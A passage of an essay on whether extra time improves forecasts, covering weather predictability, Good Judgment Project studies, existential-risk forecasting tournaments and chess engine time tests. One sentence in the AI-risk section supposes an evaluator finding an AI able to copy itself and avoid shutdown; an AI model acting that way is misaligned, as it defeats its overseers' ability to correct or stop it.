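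Another weakness is the model's assumption that forecasters are unaware of their own noise and bias. The assumption is needed because a forecaster who knows their readings are unreliable will move towards the base rate and look like someone who knows less. For example, a fully self-aware forecaster with information of 0.4 and noise of 0.4 would make the same forecasts as a noise-free one with information of 0.2. Satopää and colleagues argue that the scoring rule gave people a reason to correct any fault they knew of, so any remaining faults were unknown to them. But if cautious forecasters had already corrected for some of their noise, the accuracy lost to that noise would be classed in the model as missing information.

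Full information, a value of 1, is also something nobody could have had, because Z* includes future signals. The model does not distinguish a report that the analyst failed to read from a vote that has not taken place. Satopää and colleagues treat the superforecasters' 0.60 as a rough guide to what people could achieve. On that basis, an untrained forecaster with perfect judgement could improve from 0.13 to 0.10 by finding what the superforecasters found. The remaining 0.10, about two-fifths of the untrained group's original 0.25, could not be removed before the events happened. The unavoidable error may be smaller, since the superforecasters might have learned more from better sources.

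### Weather, where researchers can measure the limit

Nobody can rerun Iraqi politics from July 2012 with one small change to see whether the prime minister stays in office, but meteorologists can run this kind of experiment on a simulated atmosphere. In the 1960s Edward Lorenz showed that tiny differences in a system's starting state can grow until two forecasts have nothing in common, even when fixed equations govern every step. If errors always doubled at the same rate, each tenfold improvement in measuring the starting state would add the same number of days to the forecast, so observers could forecast as far ahead as they liked by measuring precisely enough.

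Lorenz suggested a stricter limit in 1969. Small-scale errors, such as a misplaced gust, grow faster than large ones and then spread to larger weather systems, so each improvement in the starting data extends the forecast by less than the one before. If successive tenfold improvements added 5 days, then 2.5, then 1.25, even perfect measurement would add no more than 10 days in total.

Researchers estimate how far ahead weather can be predicted with identical-twin experiments, in which they run one model from almost identical starting states and record when the runs differ as much as randomly chosen weather for that time of year. Zhang, Sun and colleagues, in *What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?* (2019), ran groups of ten 20-day forecasts from six starting dates, using the model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). One set had realistic starting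 differences, and another had differences a tenth as large. Even with the smaller differences, two runs from 24 December 2015 disagreed completely after 15 days. One of them predicted mild weather over northern Europe, where a cold surge arrived, and extreme cold over most of the United States, where temperatures were normal or slightly warm.

Zhang and colleagues put the practical limit for day-to-day weather forecasts in the middle latitudes at about 10 days, up from 7 days thirty years earlier. Starting data ten times as accurate would extend the limit by up to 5 days. *Reply to "Comments on 'What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?'"* (2020) records that Nedjeljka Žagar and Istvan Szunyogh disputed the study's methods. Other twin experiments have given limits of about 17 days for the middle latitudes and more than 20 for the tropics. All these estimates depend on how well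 the model reproduces the growth of errors in the real atmosphere.

Much of the progress in weather forecasting so far has come from making better use of observations. Källén and Magnusson (2013), in *Factors influencing skill improvements in the ECMWF forecasting system*, compared three decades of ECMWF forecasts with a set in which only the observations had improved. Better models, with finer resolution and better physics, contributed most. Better estimates of the starting state also contributed a lot around 2000, and additional observations contributed less. The finding applies to the middle layers of the atmosphere outside the tropics, in a period when satellites were already in use. In the southern hemisphere, where conventional observations were sparse, forecasts improved more as satellites filled the gaps. The gains from models depended both on computing power and on scientists learning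 the physics that the computers calculated.

### What machine-learned models add

Machine-learned weather models use about 40 years of reconstructed past weather to learn how one state of the atmosphere leads to the next. *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (2026) reports that their probabilistic forecasts now rival those of physics-based models up to about a month ahead, with a fraction of the computation. The machine-learned models still depend on physics-based models for training data and starting states.

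How far ahead anyone can forecast the weather depends on what they are trying to predict. Being able to give useful probabilities for a month does not mean being able to forecast the weather on a particular day a month ahead. In *S2S-JEPA*, Dong and Mengaldo (2026) argue that AI models deteriorate after two weeks largely because they are trained to predict fine details that are no longer predictable. Their own model, which predicts only slowly changing features, roughly matches ECMWF's set of physics-based forecasts and beats it on several measures in weeks five and six.

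*Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) describes forecasts that kept some skill beyond 30 days, past the two-week limit. Nobody could have made them at the time, because the method adjusted the starting state of GraphCast, a machine-learned model, until the forecast matched the weather that followed. Across 732 starting times in 2020, this cut the error at ten days by 86% on average. The same starting states improved forecasts from a second model, Pangu-Weather, by at most 21%, on day four, so much of the adjustment had evidently compensated for GraphCast's own faults.

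Noise and missing information are hard to separate in human forecasts, and weather forecasts pose a similar problem. Vonich and Hakim (2026), in *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, improved GraphCast's forecasts by similar amounts whether they corrected the starting state, the model or a mixture of the two, so they could not tell from a good fit which had been wrong. They then accepted a change to the starting state only if it also improved Pangu-Weather's forecast. This cut the gap between the two models' improvements from 64% to 10%, which suggests that the remaining changes were closer to real corrections of the data.

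These models may also be unable to measure the atmosphere's true limit. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, found that they lack the rapid growth of tiny errors that sets the limit in physics-based models. The researchers attribute this to training data that leave out small, fast processes. In the version of Pangu-Weather that advances in 24-hour steps, small errors grew slowly and forecasts were useful for 9.3 days. In the version with one-hour steps, errors grew much faster and forecasts were useful for only 2.0 days. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (2026) found that four newer models, which produce ranges of possible forecasts, also reproduce the rapid early growth poorly. Two nearly identical runs of such a model may stay close for weeks, longer than two nearly identical real atmospheres would.

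### Accuracy by horizon on Metaculus

Political and economic forecasters have no twin experiments, so they often compare the scores of forecasts made at different times before the outcome. Metaculus, a website where volunteers forecast public questions, combines their answers into a community forecast that gives recent ones more weight. How far ahead the forecast is made seems to matter surprisingly little to its accuracy. On 798 resolved yes-or-no questions, its average Brier score was about 0.15 in the last year before resolution and about 0.17 earlier than that.

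However, the two averages cover different mixtures of questions, because a question that opens and closes within six months has no forecasts from two years ahead. This can make comparing them misleading. On PredictionBook, an older site where users judge their own questions, forecasts scored worse when the outcome was less than a year away (0.162) than when it was more than five years away (0.140). A likely explanation is that more of the long-range questions had lopsided odds, such as whether some dramatic event would happen, and a forecaster can score well on those by saying that it probably won't.

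On Metaculus, events happened less often than the community forecast implied, and the gap was wider for forecasts made further ahead, much as bias mattered more at longer horizons in the tournament. Deliberation might reduce this error without any new evidence if it led forecasters to pay more attention to how often such events happen.

We can't tell from the scores how much error would remain after that correction. Following the same questions over time would avoid comparing different mixes of questions, but if the score improved from 0.17 to 0.10 over a year, the cause could still be news, further thought or better forecasters joining.

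## Do human forecasters do better when they take longer?

Mellers and colleagues looked for the benefits of thought more directly by timing forecasters in the second year of the US intelligence tournament. They studied 743 people who took part in both of the first two years and made at least 30 forecasts each. Together they made more than 150,000 forecasts on 199 questions, such as whether North Korea would test a nuclear device by April 2012. The questions stayed open for 109 days on average. Forecasters chose which questions to answer, so the researchers compared each score with other people's scores on the same question to stop anyone from looking skilful by choosing easy questions.

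People who spent longer on a question before entering a forecast tended to be more accurate. The correlation between their average time and their error was −0.30, where 0 means no relationship and −1 means a perfect inverse relationship. Error was more strongly correlated with how often people updated, measured by the number of forecasts they made per question (−0.49).

The researchers also ran a regression, which estimates how well each characteristic predicts accuracy when the others stay the same. It controlled for intelligence, political knowledge, open-mindedness, training, teamwork and the number of questions attempted. The coefficient was −0.13 for time and −0.45 for updating. This means that a forecaster who took one standard deviation longer than an otherwise similar forecaster would be predicted to have an error 0.13 standard deviations lower. With these controls, the relationship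 between time and accuracy was less than half as strong as before, while the relationship between updating and accuracy had hardly changed.

It is unclear how long these forecasters took. The paper's text gives an average of 3.60 minutes, but a table gives 3.6 and labels the unit as seconds, although the researchers had converted the times to logarithms before averaging. If 3.6 is the natural logarithm of a number of seconds, the typical time was about 37 seconds. If it is the base-10 logarithm, the typical time was over an hour. The table also lists 2 and 4 as the lowest and highest averages for individual forecasters, which is a strangely narrow range if the unit is minutes. Without knowing the unit, nobody can calculate how much accuracy changed with each extra minute.

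### Other reasons why slow forecasters might do better

The researchers did not decide who took longer, so the correlation does not show that thinking longer made anyone more accurate. The recorded time also included reading and discussion, so someone who spent ten minutes on a question about Greek debt may have spent nine of them reading the news.

Teamwork also makes it hard to isolate the effect of time, even though the researchers assigned people to teams at random. Team members took longer over their forecasts than people working alone, and in one analysis the extra time accounted for about a quarter of the teams' advantage in accuracy. But team members also shared articles, criticised each other's reasoning and may have tried harder because others depended on them. Any of these could have both improved their forecasts and lengthened the time they took.

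Some of the relationship between time and accuracy probably arises because keen, patient people both take longer and forecast better. Forecasters who took longer over their first answers also updated more often. Time spent on a visual puzzle cannot have improved a forecast about Greece's credit rating, yet a footnote in the paper reports that participants who spent longer on a test of completing visual patterns before the forecasting season later made slightly more accurate forecasts (the correlation between time on the test and forecast error was −0.12).

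The bias could also run in the opposite direction. Someone who already knows a subject well may answer both quickly and accurately, which would make thinking look less useful than it is. One result suggests that time does help. When Mellers and colleagues looked only at each person's first forecast on a question, time still predicted accuracy, although updating, as one would expect, no longer did. Slow forecasters' advantage therefore did not come only from returning later with fresh news, though it could still have come from what they read before their first forecast.

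Summaries of the study often omit these qualifications. In *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, the research group AI Impacts concludes that effort helps because deliberation time and updating "both improved accuracy". Mellers and colleagues more cautiously note that the links between teamwork, effort and accuracy have several possible causal explanations.

A randomised experiment could separate these explanations. Researchers would give every forecaster the same file on each question, block access to the internet and to other forecasters, and randomly assign time limits of, for example, one minute, ten minutes or an hour. Everyone would forecast on the same day so that nobody had later news. Some people with an hour would finish in five minutes, so the researchers would have to compare people by assigned limit rather than time used. Otherwise, keen forecasters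 would again select themselves into the longer times. The researchers could also give a random half of each group a search engine, to test whether an hour spent searching helps more than an hour spent only thinking.

Such an experiment might have to be large. Suppose one standard deviation of extra time lowers error by 0.13 standard deviations. A comparison of two groups whose times differed by that amount would need about 930 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. Researchers could use fewer people if they gave each person different time limits on different questions, because they could then compare each person's errors under different limits.

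### Returning to a question

The stronger relationship between updating and accuracy is easier to explain, because someone who returns to a question after a month has a month of extra news. In *Small steps to accuracy*, Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2020) examined updating in all four years of the same tournament, among 515 people who worked alone on 481 questions. To avoid patterns that arose by chance, they measured each person's updating habits on half of the questions and used them to predict that person's accuracy on the other half.

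The best forecasters made frequent, small revisions. On the Brier scale from 0 to 2, where lower is better, an untrained forecaster with average habits scored about 0.36. The model predicts a score of 0.33 for someone who made 2.8 forecasts per question and 0.39 for someone who made 1.1. The size of revisions mattered about as much, with a predicted score of 0.33 for someone who typically revised by 10 percentage points and 0.39 for someone who typically revised by 31.

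Updating often and making small revisions predicted accuracy at different times. How often people updated did not predict the accuracy of their first forecasts, but it was the best predictor of the accuracy of their last ones. Frequent updaters also looked at more information, so their advantage probably came mostly from searching and waiting. People who made small revisions had more accurate first forecasts and scored higher on tests of reasoning. Their revisions seem to have been smaller because their first forecasts needed less correction.

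Smaller revisions would not necessarily make forecasters more accurate. Atanasov and colleagues recalculated everyone's final forecasts as if each revision had been larger or smaller. Making the revisions 20% to 30% larger would have improved the average score by only 0.3%, so people were already revising by about the right amount. In about a fifth of forecasts, people returned to a question and repeated their previous number. Those who did this more often were slightly less accurate.

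Forecasters who update more often aren't always more accurate. Among 175 superforecasters, who averaged 5.1 forecasts per question, those who updated more often were not significantly more accurate. This may mean that once people are following a question closely, checking it more often adds little. On PredictionBook, updating had no overall relationship with accuracy, but the data are limited because few users updated at all and three people made 51% of the 9,230 updates.

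Good Judgment Inc, a company that sells forecasts and forecasting training, has tried to separate the benefit of thinking again from the benefit of newer information. In 2021 it ran a public contest with the psychologist Adam Grant to mark the publication of his book *Think Again*, so both had an interest in a positive result. Karvetski (2022), in *Forecasters Who Think Again Are More Accurate*, analysed 20,517 forecasts that 2,274 people made on 25 questions. People who made one forecast on a question scored 0.46 on average, again on the scale from 0 to 2, and people who made two scored 0.33. Further updates brought smaller improvements.

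Much of this gap could come from timing, since the contest scored a forecast every day until the forecaster changed it. Karvetski therefore compared first forecasts with revised ones that other people made on the same question on the same day. The revised forecasts still did better, with an average score of 0.278 against 0.362. This comparison holds only the date constant, though Karvetski describes it as holding information constant too. Someone revising a forecast may have followed the subject for weeks and know more about it than someone making a first forecast.

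Comparing people with themselves avoids some of this problem. Karvetski looked at 1,921 cases in which someone revised a forecast within 30 days, and found the largest improvement when the revision came on the same day as the original. This is some evidence that thinking again helps, because little news arrives in a few hours, but the forecasters gave several reasons for these quick changes in their comments. Some had misread the question or misused the website, some had changed their minds after seeing other people's forecasts, and some had done more research. Only correcting a misreading is clearly deliberation. The comparison also leaves out people who thought again and found nothing to change, so it probably exaggerates how much forecasts would improve if everyone reconsidered.

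According to AI Impacts, superforecasters predicting events 300 days ahead were more accurate than ordinary forecasters predicting events 100 days ahead. The superforecasters' skill, teamwork and research together more than made up for having 200 fewer days of news.

### Averaging a first and a second guess

Psychologists have isolated one benefit of thinking again by asking people the same question twice without giving them new evidence. In *Measuring the Crowd Within* (2008), Edward Vul and Harold Pashler asked 428 people eight factual questions, such as what percentage of the world's airports are in the United States. They then unexpectedly asked some people for a second guess immediately and others three weeks later. The second guesses were less accurate than the first, but the average of the two was more accurate than either.

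The second guesses were worse, so people had evidently not looked up the answers or reasoned their way to better ones. The improvement came from averaging out some of the noise. An immediate second guess helped about a tenth as much as a guess from another person would have, and a second guess three weeks later helped about a third as much.

The benefit depends on how similar the errors in the two guesses are. If each guess has an expected squared error of V, and the correlation between their errors is r, the average has an expected squared error of:

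V × (1 + r) / 2

If the correlation r between the errors of two guesses is 0.9, averaging them cuts the squared error by 5%. More guesses with the same correlation would bring the reduction closer to 10%, but never above it. If a delay lowers r to 0.6, averaging two guesses cuts the squared error by 20%, and the limit rises to 40%. In both cases, the second guess gives half of the maximum reduction possible from repeated guessing. A delay probably helps because people partly forget their first answer and think of different considerations.

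People can also make their guesses less similar without waiting. Stefan Herzog and Ralph Hertwig (2009), in *The Wisdom of Many in One Mind*, asked people to estimate the dates of historical events. Before the second estimate, they told some participants to assume that the first was wrong, think of reasons why, and use those reasons to produce a new one. Averaging the two estimates helped these participants more than it helped those who simply answered again, but less than averaging with someone else's estimate.

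These experiments are the clearest evidence here that people can improve an answer without new facts. The questions already had answers, and participants had some relevant knowledge. Noise in forecasts should shrink in the same way, and the BIN estimates in the previous section suggest that untrained forecasters' predictions contain a lot of noise.

### Months of debate about distant risks

Philip Tetlock, who led the Good Judgment Project with Barbara Mellers, advises forecasters not to spend time on "cloudlike" questions, where even sophisticated models do no better than chance. Whether AI will cause human extinction this century may be one of these questions, but people making decisions about AI cannot simply skip it.

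From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts forecast threats to humanity, including AI, nuclear war and pandemics. They went through four stages of forecasting and discussion. The tournament rewarded accurate forecasts and explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%.

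Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that after four months of discussion neither side had materially changed the other's views. They say this would be puzzling if people were carefully weighing faint clues about the distant future, but less so if the participants were looking for evidence that confirmed their existing views, with little risk that the outcome would soon embarrass them. In support, they point out that the strongest believers in AI risk made especially extreme forecasts about the long term but not the short term, and overestimated how worried others were about the long term.

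Some readers thought the participants had not had enough of a chance to persuade each other. In Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, Scott Alexander suggested that many had never encountered the arguments for AI risk, and that a couple of months of discussion alongside a dozen other questions was too little to absorb them. One participant complained that the tournament lacked people with substantial expertise in machine learning, and another commentator thought engagement in the teams had declined over time.

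The institute designed a follow-up study partly to test these objections. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes this eight-week adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. It ran in April and May 2023. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts from the earlier tournament, all of whom had put the risk of extinction from AI below 1%. The 11 members of the concerned group were AI safety researchers and other researchers with knowledge of AI, many recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study.

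The participants read background material, debated on an online forum and held one-to-one video calls every two weeks, in which they had to summarise each other's views. Sceptics could also question AI risk experts from DeepMind and elsewhere. Everyone estimated the chance that by 2100 AI would cause an existential catastrophe, defined as human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

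| Group | Median hours spent | Median forecast before | Median forecast after | Mean forecast before | Mean forecast after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 80 | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Concerned | 31 | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% |

The concerned group's forecasts changed only slightly, and even that change did not come mainly from the debate. Six members lowered their forecasts and none raised them. Three of the six said they did so because politicians and the public had begun to take AI risk more seriously after OpenAI released its language model GPT-4 that spring. One cited a better understanding of how often other species had gone extinct after humans arrived, which is closer to changing one's mind through discussion or study. So for at least half of those who lowered their forecasts, the extra time helped by letting them learn from new events.

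### Why the two groups still disagreed

Rosenberg and colleagues considered several explanations and found moderate evidence against one of them, that the groups had misunderstood each other. In a survey at the end, each side summarised the other's best arguments much as the other side would have. The researchers acknowledge that a deeper understanding might take longer.

The researchers also asked whether the groups disagreed because they expected different things to happen in the next few years. Participants and researchers proposed about 250 "cruxes", events that would change people's minds about the long-term risk. For the most promising ones, participants estimated how likely the event was by 2030 and what they would think about the risk if it happened. One of the best cruxes was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, or a similar group would find that an AI had dangerous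 capabilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. For a typical pair of opponents, learning the answer would reduce the gap between their forecasts from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5 on average.

Part of the reason is that the probability a forecaster expects to hold later must, on average, equal the one they hold now, as in the earlier memo example. A sceptic at 0.1% can therefore expect at most a 10% chance of ever rising above 1%. But the participants' answers also imply that most of the disagreement would remain after several more years of evidence, at least evidence on the cruxes they examined one at a time.

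The groups disagreed far less about what would eventually happen than about when. Both gave about a 90% chance that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in most economically important areas by 2100. The median sceptic gave a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make human life much worse within the next thousand years, and the median member of the concerned group gave 40%. The concerned group's median date for AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

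The two groups also started from different assumptions about how to reason. The sceptics expected the world to change slowly, as it usually has, and distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The concerned group gave such arguments more weight and compared advanced AI to the arrival of humans, which led to the extinction of many large mammals. Another 80 hours of discussion might not settle which comparison is better, because the events that would show this have not happened yet.

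Missing information explains why neither group could prove the other wrong, but not why one group's final forecast was more than 150 times the other's. If both groups had reasoned perfectly from the same evidence and starting assumptions, they would have agreed on a probability, however uncertain they were. The gap must therefore come from different evidence, different assumptions or faulty reasoning by at least one group. Longer deliberation could in principle have reduced any faulty reasoning, but it did little to narrow the gap.

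The design may make deliberation look weaker than it is. The researchers chose the sceptics from people whose forecasts were still low in the earlier tournament, which probably excluded anyone the arguments had already persuaded. Agreement is also an imperfect measure of success, because two groups can agree on a bad forecast, or reason better without their forecasts converging. Nobody can score these forecasts until much later.

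Scientists who take part in adversarial collaborations report changing their minds more often. In a survey, *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% said that beliefs had changed, 24% said they had not, and 41% said it was complicated. Some explained that their joint studies had shown when each side's theory held. Those scientists had collected new evidence together, whereas the people debating AI risk mostly had to argue over existing evidence.

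### How the tournament's short-term forecasts turned out

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The institute reported the scores in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* Superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields were almost equally accurate, and both groups did much better than a sample of educated members of the public.

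Superforecasters and experts both underestimated progress in AI, but superforecasters did so by more. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance of this happening by then, and experts had given 8.6%. Across this and three other AI benchmarks, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to what happened, compared with 24.6% for experts.

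The experts made larger errors than the superforecasters on climate technology. Their median forecast for the 2024 price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 per kilogram. The superforecasters' median was $4.50, and the actual price was $7.50. Experts also expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while superforecasters expected 0.32 million and the actual figure was 0.01 million. Expecting the world to change slowly would have helped a forecaster on the climate questions but hurt them on the AI questions.

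Despite their discussions, individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one assuming no change and the other assuming that current trends would continue. These rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events or quantities that change slowly. The median of many people's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasts, a far larger difference than that between the expert and superforecaster groups. But even the median did not clearly beat the rule that extended current trends.

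The scores have not settled the argument about extinction either, because people who did better on the short-term questions were no more likely to hold one view of long-term risk than another. The next large set of questions resolves in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave that a 1% chance, and experts gave it 9%.

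## What does extra time buy in chess, and in games with hidden cards or dice?

Strong chess programs, called engines, play far better than any human and can usually judge a move within seconds. Both players see the whole board, there are no dice or cards, and the only thing a player doesn't know is what the opponent will choose to do. Ten more minutes of thought bring no new facts, so any improvement in the move comes from computation. This makes chess a useful comparison for forecasting, where the outcome may not be known for years and people who take longer may also be reading or waiting for news.

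### Elo ratings

Players measure their strength with Elo ratings, in which only the difference between two ratings matters. If one player's rating is D points higher than the other's, that player's expected score per game is:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

In chess scoring, a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. A rating gap of 50 points gives the stronger player an expected score of 57%, a gap of 100 gives 64%, and a gap of 200 gives 76%. Because draws count, the expected score is not the chance of winning. A player could score 57% over 100 games with 57 wins and 43 losses, or with 14 wins and 86 draws. This matters for engines because the best ones draw most of their games against each other.

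### Doubling an engine's thinking time

Testers measure how much an engine gains from extra time by having it play a copy of itself that gets twice as long to think. In October 2021 the computer-chess website rebel13.nl ran this test on Stockfish 14 and Komodo Dragon 2.5, the two strongest engines at the time, using copies that averaged 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 seconds a move. It also tested nine other engines, two of which appear below.

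| Engine | Elo gain, 1 to 2 seconds | 2 to 4 seconds | 4 to 8 seconds | 8 to 16 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish 14 | +37 | +35 | +15 | +27 |
| Komodo Dragon 2.5 | +55 | +47 | +44 | +34 |
| Stockfish 11 | +88 | +81 | +74 | +54 |
| Fruit 2.1 | +121 | +114 | +124 | +112 |

The first two rows combine 5,000 games per engine between all five time settings, while the other two use only matches between neighbouring settings. Thinking sixteen times as long raised Stockfish 14's rating by 114 points and Komodo Dragon's by 180. Weaker engines gained more. Fruit, rated about 1,000 points below Stockfish 14, gained more than 110 points from every doubling, and its gains showed little sign of shrinking. Stockfish 14 gained more from the last doubling than from the one before, but this may well be chance, because the sixteen-second copy played only 1,000 games.

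An older engine tested over a wider range shows the decline more clearly. In *Doubling of time control*, a thread on a computer-chess forum, a member called fastgm reported that successive doublings of Komodo 9.3's time added 144, 133, 112, 101, 93, 73, 59 and 51 points. The engine gained 766 points in all from having 256 times as long, but only 51 of them came from the last doubling, which added about as much time as all the earlier ones combined.

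### Why the gains shrink

An engine that already plays close to perfectly has few mistakes left to correct. More time can improve the result only when it leads the engine to a different move that turns a loss into a draw or a draw into a win. If ten moves all keep a draw with best play, the result is the same whichever one the engine chooses.

Draws also shrink rating differences. Stockfish 14 with two seconds a move scored 55.4% against a copy with one second, and 84.1% of the games were draws. The slower copy therefore won about 13% of the games and lost fewer than 3%, which is about five wins for every loss, yet its gain was only 38 Elo. Komodo Dragon's slower copy won about 81% of the games that had a winner when it had two seconds against one, and about 92% when it had sixteen against eight, although the second figure is rough because so few games had a winner. The Elo gain fell from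 52 to 24 between those two settings. Extra time still helped Komodo Dragon outplay its faster copy, but more of the games were drawn.

Matches between copies can mislead in other ways. The copies evaluate positions identically and differ only in how far they search, so the one that searches further finds nearly everything the other finds, and more. A different engine may account for features of a position that both copies miss, so an engine usually gains less from searching further against outside opponents than against itself. The tests also can't detect mistakes that both copies make. The ratings at rebel13.nl are labeled "imaginary" for this reason.

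Engines have improved since 2021, and the gains from extra time have probably shrunk further. In a March 2026 forum thread, *I wonder what is the thinking game that engines earn most elo*, Uri Blass wrote that doubling an engine's speed once added about 70 Elo but adds almost nothing to today's top engines. Another member disputed his reasoning. Blass's figure is one enthusiast's impression, and predictions of this kind have a poor record. According to rebel13.nl, people in the 1990s said that all games would be draws once engines looked 14 half-moves ahead, and Stockfish 14 looked about twice that far ahead.

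### Training in place of searching

A game-playing program can compute before the game, by training, or during it, by searching possible sequences of moves. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured how well training and search substitute for each other in Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing pieces and each tries to connect two sides of the board. Jones trained about 200 neural networks with AlphaZero's self-play method, on boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9, and saved 2,800 copies at different stages of training to play one another.

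On the largest board, ten times as much training let a program reach the same rating with about a fifteenth of the search. A program that had needed to examine 300 positions before each move would need only about 20. Jones had expected search to take much less compute than training for the same gain in strength. Jones's explanation is that search has to find a good move only for the current position, whereas training has to improve play in every position that might arise. But training happens once and search happens at every move, so the better choice depends on how many games the program will play.

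Hex has no draws, but the gains from more computation still flattened as programs approached perfect play, so draws don't fully explain why engines' gains shrink. Before that point, each tenfold increase in training computation added about 500 Elo, and a program with twice as much computation as its opponent won about two-thirds of their games.

A simple model gives the same two-thirds win rate. Each player draws as many random numbers as it has units of computation, and whoever has the highest number wins. If one player draws 200 numbers and the other 100, each of the 300 is equally likely to be the highest, so the first player wins two-thirds of the time. Jones thinks the match may be a coincidence. If it isn't, extra computation in Hex resembles making more independent tries and keeping the best one, which works only if the program can recognise the best one.

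### People with less time

Human players also get worse when they have less time. Christopher Chabris and Eliot Hearst (2003) used an engine to count blunders, which they generally defined as moves at least 1.5 pawns worse than the engine's choice. They compared grandmasters' rapid games at six annual tournaments in Monaco, where players averaged less than 30 seconds a move, with classical games between the same players at about three minutes a move. The grandmasters made 5.02 blunders per 1,000 moves in the classical games and 6.85 in the rapid ones. In rapid games where they could not see the board, they made 7.63.

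Chabris and Hearst called the loss from faster play substantial. Gobet replied in *Forward search, pattern recognition and visualization in expert chess* that players had less than a sixth of the time and made only 36.5% more blunders, an increase of fewer than two per 1,000 moves. Gobet argued that such a large cut in time should have hurt grandmasters more if they owed their strength mainly to calculating ahead. But one blunder often decides a game at this level. With about 49 moves per player in each rapid game, the increase amounts to one extra blunder per player every eleven games. Gobet also pointed out that counting blunders misses games that players lose through many small errors.

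Jeremic, Vukmirovic and Radojicic (2010), in *Does Playing Blindfold Chess Reduce the Quality of Game*, checked 396 rapid games from the same tournaments with a stronger engine and found 7.21 blunders per 1,000 moves. The rate was lower, at 5.84, in the 2002 to 2007 tournaments. They suggest that players had become used to faster play after the World Chess Federation shortened most games in 2000, though the later players also had higher ratings. Either way, better preparation seems to have made up for some of the missing time, much as training replaced search in Hex.

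Other studies suggest that experts gain a lot from rapid recognition. Gobet and Simon (1996), in *The Roles of Recognition Processes and Look-Ahead Search*, examined matches in which Garry Kasparov, then the strongest player in the world, played four to eight members of a national team at once. They found that he performed only slightly below his usual rating, but the difference of about 100 points would have cut his expected score against an equally rated opponent from 50% to 36% and dropped him to around tenth in the world.

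*The Effects of Speed on Skilled Chess Performance* (Burns, 2004) analysed three samples of blitz tournaments, in which each game lasts about five minutes. Results in these games accounted for up to 81% of the variation in players' ratings, although the players had less than 5% of the normal time. This is strong evidence that the same people are good at fast and slow chess. It doesn't show that people play nearly as well in blitz, because the best players could still finish on top if everyone played much worse.

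The most direct evidence on the value of thinking itself comes from comparing the same person's choices in the same position. In *The role of intuition and deliberative thinking in experts' superior tactical decision-making*, Moxley, Ericsson and colleagues (2012) gave players tactical problems and used an engine to compare the move each player favoured at the start with the one they chose after deliberating. Both experts and weaker players chose better moves after deliberating, on both easy and hard problems.

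### Why slower moves are often worse

Records of real games seem to contradict this. *Speed, Quality, and the Optimal Timing of Complex Decisions* (Sunde, Zegners and Strittmatter, 2022) examined 80,359 moves from 1,592 professional games between players rated at least 2500. Players averaged 2.7 minutes a move and found the engine's first choice 56.5% of the time. Each extra minute spent on a move was associated with a 2.3-percentage-point lower chance of finding that choice. *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2016) also found that players blundered more often on moves they had spent longer on.

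Longer thinking can look harmful because players choose how long to think, and they take longer when they are in difficulty. Suppose a player finds the best move in easy positions 90% of the time after one minute and 95% after five. In hard positions the figures are 30% and 50%. Extra time helps in both cases. But if the player spends one minute on easy positions and five on hard ones, the quick moves will be right 90% of the time and the slow ones only 50%.

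Sunde and colleagues tried to allow for difficulty by measuring how many positions the engine had to examine, how far the best move was ahead of the second best, and how much time the player had left. They also compared each player's moves only with that player's other moves in the same game. Slower moves were still worse, by 1.6 percentage points a minute. But engines and people don't always find the same positions hard. A grandmaster may overlook a clearly best move because it breaks a familiar pattern, even though an engine finds it at once.

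Even a perfect measure of difficulty would not solve the problem. Two equally good players can face the same position, and one may happen to notice the winning idea in ten seconds while the other keeps searching. The quick move is then better than the slow one, but the second player was still right to keep thinking. Sunde and colleagues describe this effect themselves, using a model in which a player gathers noisy impressions of each move until one move seems good enough. In the model, thinking longer adds useful information, yet slower decisions are worse on average because players decide the clear cases early.

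They also suggest that longer thought doesn't help players find the best move in complicated positions, because the link between slowness and error was stronger there. The data support this only weakly, since the pattern reversed when they measured how many pawns' worth of advantage a move lost instead of whether it was the best move.

The time left on the clock is a better guide to the value of thinking than the time used, because it limits how long a player can think, whatever the position. When Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan compared players of similar strength in positions where blunders were about equally easy to make, players with more time left blundered less. The benefit was proportionally greater for stronger players. In the same games, mistakes were more common when players used more time.

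Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring resource-rational planning under time pressure in online chess*, compared players who faced the same position with different amounts of time. They picked two positions that had each come up more than 12,000 times in two years of games on the website Lichess, with starting clocks from one minute to fifteen. In the first position, an engine looking a single half-move ahead chose the best move, and players with more time did no better. In the second, searching 15 half-moves ahead led to a move that raised the chance of winning by about 15 percentage points. Players in slower games chose better moves in that position, though the improvement soon levelled off.

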